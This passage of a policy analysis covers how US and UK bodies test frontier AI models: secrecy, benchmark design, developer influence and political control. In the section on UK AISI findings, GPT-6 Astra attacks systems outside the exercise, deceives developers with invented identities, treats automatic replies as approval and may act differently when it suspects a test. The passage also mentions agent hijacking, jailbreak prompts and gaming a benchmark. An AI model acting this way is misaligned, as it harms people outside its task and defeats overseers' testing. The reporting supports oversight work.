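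Even if some passages are classified, the government normally has to release the rest. FOIA requires agencies to hand over "any reasonably segregable portion" of a record after removing the exempt parts, as quoted in a ruling from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. The government says that no such portion exists, which is hard to believe because the document presumably repeats the 30-day access period that is already public in Trump's order. A judge can settle the matter by reading the seven pages in private.

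The government has a better argument for withholding the names of the trusted partners. It says the names come from confidential customer lists, which FOIA protects as commercial information. The first of these records is dated 25 June, about five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing organisations for early access before they had finished the document that was supposed to govern it.

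Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons as of 6 November.

### Twenty-five years of weapons tests

The Pentagon made a similar decision the same week the White House finished its framework. On 30 July Amy Henninger, who directs its weapons testing office, removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) says readers now need a military identity card, which requires an FBI background check. The reports described problems with the effectiveness and maintenance of major weapons, including the F-35 fighter, whose programme costs $1.6 trillion.

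The Pentagon justified the removal with a version of the compilation argument, saying that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". AI probably does make such work easier. But foreign intelligence services had up to 25 years to download the reports, and very likely did, so the removal mostly affects American readers who kept no copies. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that laws from 1983 and 2011 require the reports to be unclassified and online.

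The case shows how far officials can take the compilation argument when they don't have to meet the standards for classification. The Pentagon moved the reports to a restricted network without classifying them, so nobody had to identify the damage each one would do if made public or set a date for its release. The government could treat a series of AI evaluations the same way. It would have less reason to, because a weakness in a fighter aircraft may last for decades, while a weakness in an AI model usually matters only until the developer repairs or replaces it.

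Public test reports also help protect the tester. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon had cut its testing office from 126 staff to 30 and removed 90 programmes from the office's oversight. Readers of the office's annual reports could have seen how much less it was testing. Now they would have to rely on the auditors, and officials blocked the auditors' F-35 report this year by labelling it controlled unclassified information.

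### Waiting or asking for declassification

Classified records of lasting historical value become public automatically after 25 years, unless an agency has an approved exemption (ISOO, 2026). Such records of a 2026 test would therefore become public in 2051. Twenty-five years is about 186 times as long as a model typically leads Epoch AI's index, so the records will be useful to historians but not to people choosing a model. This timetable doesn't apply to Restricted Data.

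The executive order tells officials to choose an earlier declassification date or event whenever they can, based on how long the information will stay sensitive. The official who classified Model X's score could set it to be declassified six months after the model's public release, or when the NSA retires the benchmark. Either would fit the existing rules, and the NSA would lose nothing if a newer model had already done better on the same test.

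Anyone may also ask an agency to review a particular record for release. The agency has a year to make its first decision. If it misses that deadline, the person who asked can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose decision is final unless the president overrules it. Under ISOO's August notice, the panel may send the case back to the agency, which then gets another year and 30 days. Someone who asked on 1 July 2026 for Model X's score could still be waiting for a first decision at the end of July 2028, even if the panel took no time.

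The panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, and more than half arose because an agency had missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). With that backlog, this route is close to useless for warning people about a current model. It could still be worth using once, because the panel publishes its decisions and agencies have to follow them. A single ruling that scores for withdrawn models need no protection could release many of those scores.

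### Writing for release

A quicker method is to put classified details in a separate addendum, as Executive Order 13526 tells agencies to do when those details make up only a small part of a document. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) about the administration's limits on access to models, a group of senators asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. The NNSA similarly wrote its list of signs of nuclear weapons conversations so that Anthropic's staff could read it.

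Officials who test a model, write the summary and keep the full report can leave out of the summary whatever embarrasses them. Someone from outside the agency with a security clearance could read the full report and confirm that the summary is fair without revealing anything else.

Details of a software flaw should be published after its repair, when they help defenders, because publishing them earlier helps attackers. The US government already uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide when to reveal flaws it finds. The White House published the current charter in 2017. An agency that learns of a previously unknown flaw brings it to an interagency board, which weighs the benefit of a repair against the flaw's usefulness for spying or police work. In most cases, the charter favours telling the software's maker, who can then repair the flaw before the details become public.

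A model that finds hundreds of flaws could overwhelm this procedure. On 13 May members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to Cairncross that AI could find and exploit flaws on a scale that existing processes were "not equipped to handle". According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), GOLD EAGLE is meant to get repairs to the operators of important systems before attackers learn of the flaws. Any delay in publishing test reports should have a time limit. A rule that allows publication only after the repair would keep a report secret permanently if nobody made the repair, which is why security researchers commonly set a deadline of about 90 days.

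### Public scores on hidden questions

A tester can publish a model's score but keep the questions secret from developers, so that their models can't memorise the answers. NIST presented a programme of this kind in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme, AI Technology Evaluation, will provide "exclusive data" for grading models in selected areas.

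A single score reveals very little about the test. A test of 100 questions has 101 possible scores, so one score carries less information than the answers to seven yes-or-no questions, which is too little to reconstruct even one realistic cyber task.

Repeated attempts are a bigger problem. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 50 percent, and reports only the best result. If the versions make mistakes independently, luck will raise the best score to about 59 percent. Real versions would share many mistakes, so the advantage would be smaller, but NIST would still need to limit the number of submissions or publish every result.

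Readers also have to trust that the hidden questions are good, as they did with the private benchmarks in CAISI's DeepSeek report. A tester can earn some of that trust by publishing a few sample questions at the start and the whole set when it retires the test.

### Sorting one report

Suppose the government's report on Model X is ready on the day the model goes on sale. Besides the benchmark score, it records that the model took over a practice network in 3 of 10 attempts and found 12 previously unknown flaws in a widely used web server. The table sorts the report's contents.

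| Part of the report | Release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested, safeguards, token budget | Now | Readers need these to interpret any score |
| Three takeovers in ten attempts | Now | Warns defenders without showing how the model did it |
| The number of flaws found | Now | Shows the scale of the problem but not where to attack |
| Details of the 12 flaws | After repair, with a deadline | Attackers could use them today |
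| Prompts that got round the safeguards | After the developer has blocked them | The same prompts would work for anyone |
| Benchmark tasks and full records of the attacks | When the tester retires the tasks, with dangerous passages removed | Models could learn the answers |
| Intelligence about foreign hackers | Keep secret | Could expose how the government got it |
| Any nuclear weapons design details | Keep secret | Restricted Data |

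It is harder to decide whether the score of 74 should be released. If the NSA published its scores and also said which models were covered, readers would soon work out the threshold. For example, if a model that scored 71 was covered and one that scored 69 was not, they would know the threshold was between 69 and 71. The NSA could publish the threshold too, but developers might then train models to score just below it. A better solution is to use separate sets of tasks, one to decide which models are covered and another to produce public scores. That would cost more, but the public scores would no longer reveal the threshold exactly.

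UK AISI already publishes much of what the table marks for immediate release. Its April report on Claude Mythos Preview gave the number of attempts, the steps completed and the token budget when the public couldn't use the model. UK AISI has also published its own failures, including the test runs in which agents acted against real people and organisations. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out shortly before the model's planned release for download, which gave defenders a little time to prepare. UK AISI doesn't publish everything, and readers know little about what its criminal misuse team has found.

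Part of the difference is that a British score has no automatic consequences. No model becomes "covered" because of its score on "The Last Ones", so a developer has less to gain by training a model to fail there, and UK AISI has no threshold to hide. The NSA therefore has a real reason to guard its benchmark that UK AISI lacks. That reason doesn't extend to CAISI's ordinary unclassified reports, which CAISI was publishing until officials told it to stop.

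## How the tested companies can influence the tester

After UK AISI publishes an embarrassing result about a model, it still needs the developer's permission to test the next one. CAISI also needs permission, regardless of what the White House lets it publish. Both therefore have an incentive to keep the companies happy. For more than fifty years, economists and political scientists have studied how such incentives affect public bodies, mostly under the name of regulatory capture.

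### What counts as capture

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An established firm may welcome a licensing rule, for example, because the rule keeps competitors out. Most commentators who accuse AI companies of capture have this version in mind, according to Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*

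Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) fits AI testing better. In their model, a legislature relies on an agency to find out what a firm knows about its costs. The agency can hide what it learns, and the firm can reward it for doing so. If the legislature could see the same evidence, the firm would gain nothing by winning the agency over. CAISI can't set prices or grant licences, so the main favour it could do a company is to hide or soften a finding.

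Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that people diagnosed capture too easily. They asked anyone alleging it to define the public interest in a way that others can dispute, give evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and give evidence that the industry's own actions plausibly caused the shift. If CAISI dropped a test that OpenAI disliked, that alone would not prove capture, because the test might have been bad.

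Wei and colleagues use a similar definition and stress that much industry influence is useful. OpenAI's engineers know things about their models that no official could work out alone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture can happen without corruption, and that doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups threatened by AI could also try to sway a central regulator.

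### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They promised anonymity and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and "information management", such as withholding awkward facts, in nine. Officials' deference to the status of technology executives came up in seven, as did the media. Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. Most did not think companies had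 already captured American AI policy.

These numbers show how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any decision. The list may have prompted some of the answers, and the sample wasn't random. The interviews took place about six months before the first American testing agreements, and the only interviewees from government were a current and a former congressional staffer. The study is a good guide to where to look for influence over a tester, but it contains no evidence about any actual tester.

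In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the ways companies can capture regulation into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. They say they didn't try to measure the extent of capture, and their count depends on what journalists choose to report.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct measurement. It examined 2,664 substantial comments that people and organisations sent to federal agencies about 40 possible AI rules or requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory that companies capture agencies by overwhelming officials with technical material. However, companies face more competition in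 public comments than in any other channel, and in a testing agreement the developer is often the only source of information.

### Access that a company can withdraw

OpenAI describes its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI as voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company could leave either agreement, or stay and cooperate less. It would not have to threaten the testers, because they can foresee either outcome.

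A small model, which is only an illustration, shows how that risk could affect a decision to publish. Suppose a tester has found something damaging. Publishing it brings a benefit B, which includes the warning to defenders and the tester's reputation for honesty. With probability p, the developer responds by ending the tester's access, which is worth V a year. The tester values each year's access at d times the year before, where d is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Future access is then worth V(d + d² + d³ + …), which adds up to V × d/(1 − d). The tester publishes only if

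B > p × V × d/(1 − d)

Let V be 1, so that value is measured in years of access, and let d be 0.9. All future access is then worth 9. If p is 0.3, the tester publishes only findings worth more than 2.7 years of access. If p is 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.45. The tester would publish a finding worth one year of access in the second case but not in the first, although the tester is equally honest in both.

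A legal right of access would bring both p and the bar close to zero. But a company could obey the law and still withhold anything the law doesn't mention, such as early checkpoints or the model's written reasoning. If those extras make up a fifth of the value of access, and the company withdraws them with probability 0.3, the bar is 0.54, so the tester would now publish the finding worth one year.

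In the model, a tester that expects to last for decades has more future access to lose. If d is only 0.5, the bar at p = 0.3 drops from 2.7 to 0.3. Making CAISI permanent would probably make it better at its job, but without a legal right of access, it would also give companies more leverage over it.

Close cooperation also gives the tester more to lose. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes, internal policy documents and versions of its models with some protections removed, and the two met weekly, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. UK AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its systems in response. The public benefited from this work, but UK AISI would not want to lose the access that made it possible.

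The model leaves out the risk of withholding a finding. If METR or a journalist might soon find the same problem, the tester risks embarrassment or worse, which is a further reason to publish. The model also assumes that the tester either publishes a finding fully or withholds it, but a nervous tester could place it deep in a long report or never run the test.

Nobody knows the real value of p. No developer is publicly known to have cut off CAISI or UK AISI over an unwelcome result. A company that did so would look as if it had something to hide, and the American government showed with Fable 5 that it has ways to respond. Private evaluators are more exposed, since developers can limit their access or stop using them, as the Associated Press points out.

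### Information that only the developer has

Even a tester with guaranteed access relies on the developer to explain the model being tested. The developer knows how the checkpoint differs from the product, what data the model was trained on and how the filters work. An interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

Small omissions by a company can change how testers interpret a result. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Six days later it added an explanation of which alignment tests it had constructed after training, and of how its "honeypot" test, which tempts a model to misbehave, related to the training and to the Hugging Face break-in. A model trained on similar temptations may pass such a test and still misbehave elsewhere. To its credit, OpenAI made the clarification itself,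 but a tester who had planned around the first version would have had less information.

Even developers that withhold nothing can influence which tests the government runs. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the June 2026 OpenAI proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, urges CAISI to give priority to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. That would bring more scrutiny to OpenAI's own laboratories, so it is hard to see as self-serving. OpenAI also recommends that evaluations of models for federal use cover the system as sold, with its safeguards on. This makes sense for a buyer, but if CAISI tested only that way, the scores would usually look better for the developer.

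### Staff who move between laboratories and government

By February 2024, UK AISI had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford University, according to its progress report. A former Anthropic researcher directed CAISI for a few days in April 2026. People with these backgrounds may be lenient with a company because they hope to work there, have friends there or share its view of which risks are real.

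Staff hired from the laboratories may also be harder to fool. If a laboratory says a file will take a month to produce, a former DeepMind engineer can probably tell whether that is true. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought AI had few credible leaders outside industry, so a tester that refused to hire from the laboratories might struggle to hire at all.

The clearest examples of a revolving door in AI come from lawmaking. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in American AI policy. Staff movement between AI companies and the government's testers is easy to document, but there is no public evidence that it has changed a finding.

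OpenAI's proposal for temporary "tours of duty" in government could increase this influence. Higher pay already draws government testers to the laboratories, and a tester who plans to return to OpenAI next year has a stronger reason to treat the company leniently than one who left it for good.

### Who writes the public account

UK AISI's first published results, in May 2024, covered five models without naming them, according to Longterm Wiki. It isn't clear whether the developers asked for anonymity. Anonymous results can help researchers but not customers choosing between products.

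By August 2026 UK AISI was naming companies. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), UK AISI's report on agents that had acted against real people during a cyber test attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own published account named GPT-5.6 Sol but attributed the other actions to models "from another lab". Both accounts are accurate, but only UK AISI's lets readers compare the two companies.

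OpenAI's 2026 proposal would have CAISI run the evaluations and recommend changes, and would require developers to "publicly disclose evaluation findings and how they responded". Mandatory disclosure would be better than no disclosure, but a developer that writes the public account can put its best result first and its worst in an appendix. CAISI would need its own right to publish to correct a misleading account.

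CAISI's current silence is poor evidence of company influence, because White House officials ordered it. At the time, according to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI was telling officials that CAISI was important and should keep its power.

### DualChem and the contractor's ties

A company can also influence a test through the contractor that builds it. In autumn 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests and evaluation systems for companies and governments, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the questions cover subjects with both harmless and harmful uses, such as molecular design and synthesis. The two organisations had announced a research agreement in February 2025. Scale's head of policy said that the partnership grew out of the company's contacts with the institute and that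 the government chose chemistry as the subject.

Scale has tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

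Scale's ties to developers are a fair reason for concern. In June 2025, four months after its agreement with the institute, Meta took a 49% stake in Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta, which builds models that the government might want to test with DualChem. This doesn't show that Scale biased the questions or shared them, and the unflattering result for the models as a group is mild evidence that Scale didn't set out to please the industry.

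A leak would be hard to notice. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of the questions, and its developer obtains 60 of the 600 and trains the model to refuse those. The answering rate would fall to 72%, and the model would look more cautious without being any safer. Scale says it holds the questions back, but the government has to trust Scale on that. CAISI could check by writing a second set of questions itself and looking for models that do much better on Scale's set than on its own.

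### Testing in return for overriding state laws

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed protecting companies from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let the federal government review their models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025). States could then have lost the power to enforce those rules against a company that could presumably stop volunteering for reviews later.

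OpenAI's 2026 version would require more of developers. It would make CAISI's tests mandatory for the most capable models and add to federal law the main duties from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, such as annual audits and incident reports. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks, but states could still legislate on matters such as child protection. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI argues that no state can match the federal government's expertise and access.

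There is a good case for one national standard, since three slightly different reports on the same model add little safety. But OpenAI's proposal could end state laws before federal testing begins. It would have Congress override the state laws once the federal framework is in place, while mandatory testing would wait until CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. If CAISI's funding stalled in between, neither the state laws nor the federal tests would be in force. Congress could avoid this by delaying the override until CAISI had completed, say, ten evaluations under the new law.

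The trade also gives companies a reason to support a tester they would otherwise resist. It would be capture, as Carpenter and Moss define the term, if industry lobbying secured the override and left the public with weaker rules than the states had provided, but not if the public got stronger protection in return.

### Why would OpenAI want a stronger tester?

OpenAI has asked the government to fund CAISI properly, make it permanent, let it hire quickly and give it access to classified computers. The company also wants CAISI to do the main testing instead of the NSA, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

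A suspicious reader could explain OpenAI's plan by self-interest. OpenAI has worked with CAISI since 2024 and gets on well with it, whereas the NSA is secretive and has its own uses for models that can hack. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a release, even by missing its deadline. Mandatory tests would also burden a newer rival more than OpenAI, which already takes part in testing. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described this motive, saying that a large company may try to turn its existing practice into law so that competitors have to match it.

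But OpenAI also has reasons to want a competent tester. In 2025, CAISI found two unknown flaws in its ChatGPT Agent and combined them with agent hijacking to build an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet. The company got free expert help with a product already on sale. A respected tester could also reassure customers and give a company some protection against officials who act on a rumour. People with no stake in OpenAI can also want to keep testing from becoming a licensing regime. Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thinks the way to prevent this is mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency.

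The details of OpenAI's proposal are better evidence of what it wants than the fact that it lobbied. OpenAI asks for outside assessments of the models it uses internally and for legal protection for whistleblowers, which a company that only wanted a lenient tester would be unlikely to request. But it also insists on being able to release a model when CAISI is late, and it would have less reason to do so if it only wanted good testing. OpenAI probably wants a tester that is competent, predictable and unable to block its releases, and most companies would choose the same.

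### Unwelcome results from UK AISI

UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, yet it has published unfavorable findings about a company whose models it tests. On 28 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out complete supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The targets were outside the exercise. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

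UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a system that wasn't listed. It often requested permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

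UK AISI also reported the test's limits. It had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, which are supposed to block this behaviour, and Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation. These caveats help OpenAI, but the finding is still unwelcome. Although a company can present hacking skill as a sign of a powerful model, it can't easily boast that the model attacks people it was told to leave alone.

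The second unwelcome report was more ambiguous. On 1 December UK AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over "Zero Energy", a well-defended practice network with no planted weaknesses, in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI also disclosed that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models skip the outer machines and go straight to protected ones. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber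 testini beş saatte*.

That reply also shows that UK AISI still had early access to OpenAI's models, very probably after the September report. This is encouraging, but only weak evidence that p is low. By then, UK AISI had published two reports that were awkward for OpenAI, in August and September. If each report had a 30% chance of ending access, UK AISI would have kept access through both about half the time. If the chance were 5%, it would have kept access 90% of the time.

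A company has less to fear from a bad test result if it is published after the launch. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but published its results 25 days after OpenAI began rolling it out. The December report came about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. Careful analysis could easily explain both delays, and nothing suggests that OpenAI asked for them.

Published reports show that UK AISI sometimes resists pressure, so voluntary access does not always silence a tester. They cannot show how often it resists, because outsiders cannot count the findings it softened or left out.

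### Remedies

A legal right of access would reduce companies' influence the most, because that influence comes from the threat to withhold access. The law would have to list what the tester gets, including the model without its filters, its written reasoning and the version meant for release. It would also need a rule about timing, because under OpenAI's plan a developer could answer questions slowly, wait for the deadline to pass and release the model. If the testing period started only when the tester had everything on the list, a company that stalled would delay its own release.

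The tester should have a right to publish its findings as well as a right of access, since secret findings are of little use to the public. The developer could have two weeks to point out errors, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but no veto. If it disagreed with the conclusions, it could publish a reply, as OpenAI did in December. A statutory duty to publish would be better still, because the tester couldn't be blamed for publishing and a company would gain nothing by punishing it.

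A cooling-off period that stopped testers from joining a company for a year after testing its models would give them less reason to favor the company in the hope of a job there. It would also put off some of the people the tester most needs, who might not join if doing so limited where they could work next. Wei and colleagues note this conflict between independence and expertise. A narrower rule would bar new staff from testing their former employer's models and require them to sell their shares in it. A recruit from Anthropic who kept her shares would also have an interest in OpenAI's results, because a bad score for a rival could raise the value of her shares.

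Disclosure takes little effort, but most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules could restrain industry influence by themselves. For contractors, disclosure would still reveal important facts, such as who owns the company, which developers pay it and who has seen the test questions. The tester could also announce each evaluation when it begins and later record whether it published the result. Readers could then see which results were unpublished and ask about them. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason.

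## How political leaders can influence the tester

A legal right to see a model and publish the results would protect CAISI from OpenAI, but not from the White House. In June 2026, the officials in charge of CAISI told it to stop publishing, while OpenAI was urging them to preserve CAISI's power.

Political control occurs when office-holders bend the findings of a public body beneath them to serve their own interests. In industry capture, a company can withhold a model or offer a tester a job, whereas a president can dismiss the director, move the staff or give the work to another agency. A company usually wants a milder finding about its own model, while a politician may want a finding softened to help an ally, made harsher to justify a restriction, or aimed at a company he dislikes.

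Officials can skew an evaluation without altering any results. Suppose two companies' models are equally safe, and each has a 5% chance of failing any one test. If officials order 20 independent tests of the first model and five of the second, the first has about a 64% chance of failing at least once, and the second about 23%. Every result would be accurate, but the first company would probably look worse. Readers therefore need to know who chose the tests and whether every company faced the same ones.

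There is no public evidence that an official has altered a CAISI finding. The events of 2026 show only that officials had the means to do it, and much of what is known about those events comes from unnamed sources.

### Appointing and dismissing the director

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and held the job for four days, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Hindustan Times reported that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. CNews' *Директор по ИИ в администрации Трампа подал в отставку, проработав три месяца* (2026) attributes the same explanation to the Washington Post's sources. His removal is well established, but the reports about the motive rely on unnamed sources.

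The director's removal may have been innocent, since he had just left Anthropic and would have had a conflict of interest in testing its models. But the people who appointed him presumably knew where he had worked and could have kept him out of Anthropic's evaluations. His removal also makes later findings harder to trust. If CAISI published a harsh report on Anthropic, readers could suspect that the new director was protecting his job, even if every figure was right.

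The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had no known ties to AI companies. He resigned in July after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration gave no reason. He left days after the release of Kimi K3, while officials were arguing over whether to restrict Chinese models, but the timing alone is very weak evidence of a connection.

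Arvind Raman, NIST's director, has been acting head since then. On 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre still had no permanent leader. An acting head who also runs another agency has less time to defend the testers and may find it hard to refuse a request from the officials who will choose the permanent director.

### Reporting lines

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* adds that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. These details come from two unnamed officials,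 one at the White House and one at Commerce.

Two former officials, also unnamed, told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. They may have been describing the same change, although there is only one White House office in their account, and no move. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Informal pressure is harder to trace than a written order, which leaves a document that Congress or a court can demand. If an official calls a tester and suggests leaving out a table, the records may show only that the Commerce Department approved the report in the normal way.

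The White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which is plausible because the officials who received Amazon's findings in the Fable 5 dispute had played no part in the earlier tests. But the White House doesn't need to manage CAISI's testers to get results quickly. CAISI could have sent its results to the White House on the day it finished them.

Leaders can also give the work to somebody else, which could leave the tester independent but without influence. Executive Order 14409 leaves CAISI out, and so does a national security memo from the same week, although the memo's section on AI threats mentions security officials, according to the Hindustan Times. NDTV pointed out that the participants in GOLD EAGLE included CAISI's parent department but not CAISI itself.

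Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its chair, Jay Clayton, is also the Director of National Intelligence. A month later, the Justice Department set up a task force to work with Clayton on protecting American AI from foreign states, criminal groups and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

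It is unclear whether Clayton can direct CAISI's work. His main job is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. A report that an American model is dangerous could make that job harder, so he would be a poor choice to decide whether to publish it.

### The designation of Anthropic

The clearest case of the government acting against one company arose from Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, and his department then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems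 within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The government used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside the first designation on 27 August. The law she applied covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that a supplier openly enforcing its contract is not an adversary. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

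On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives didn't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

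National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that the California judge granted a permanent injunction, but that the other designation still binds contractors. Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling by 13 November.

None of this followed from a model evaluation, but the Washington ruling could affect how companies view evaluations. The majority cited occasions when Claude had refused the government's requests, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that Anthropic later resolved those problems. If CAISI reported in a model's favour that it refuses 95% of dangerous requests, the Pentagon could cite some of the same refusals as a sign that the model is unreliable. A company that fears this has a reason to weaken its safeguards or show the testers less.

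The administration's treatment of Anthropic has been mixed. By May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). That also makes it harder to believe that officials thought Claude was too risky to use. The White House has put pressure on OpenAI too, asking it to limit GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American company before a release.

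In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that both companies would need the government to approve their lists of early users. A White House official denied that the government provides "approvals for AI releases", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The records in Protect Democracy's lawsuit fit CNBC's account better, because the government's list describes letters telling companies which partners could have a model.

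Retaliation against a single critic therefore explains only part of the record. Judge Lin's finding is strong evidence that retaliation explains the designation, or at least the half she reviewed. The requests to OpenAI look more like a general wish to control powerful models. That wish can also affect a tester, because officials who hold back a model will want evidence that their decision was right.

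### Britain's place in the queue

A president who controls the American testers may still face an embarrassing report from a foreign tester. Until September 2026, UK AISI was well placed to write one. In June, a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

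Anthropic did not give UK AISI its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before launching it on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had released a model without a British test beforehand. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in the British government, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

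On 24 September Politico reported a possible reason: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. All three sources are unnamed, and the American official defended the request.

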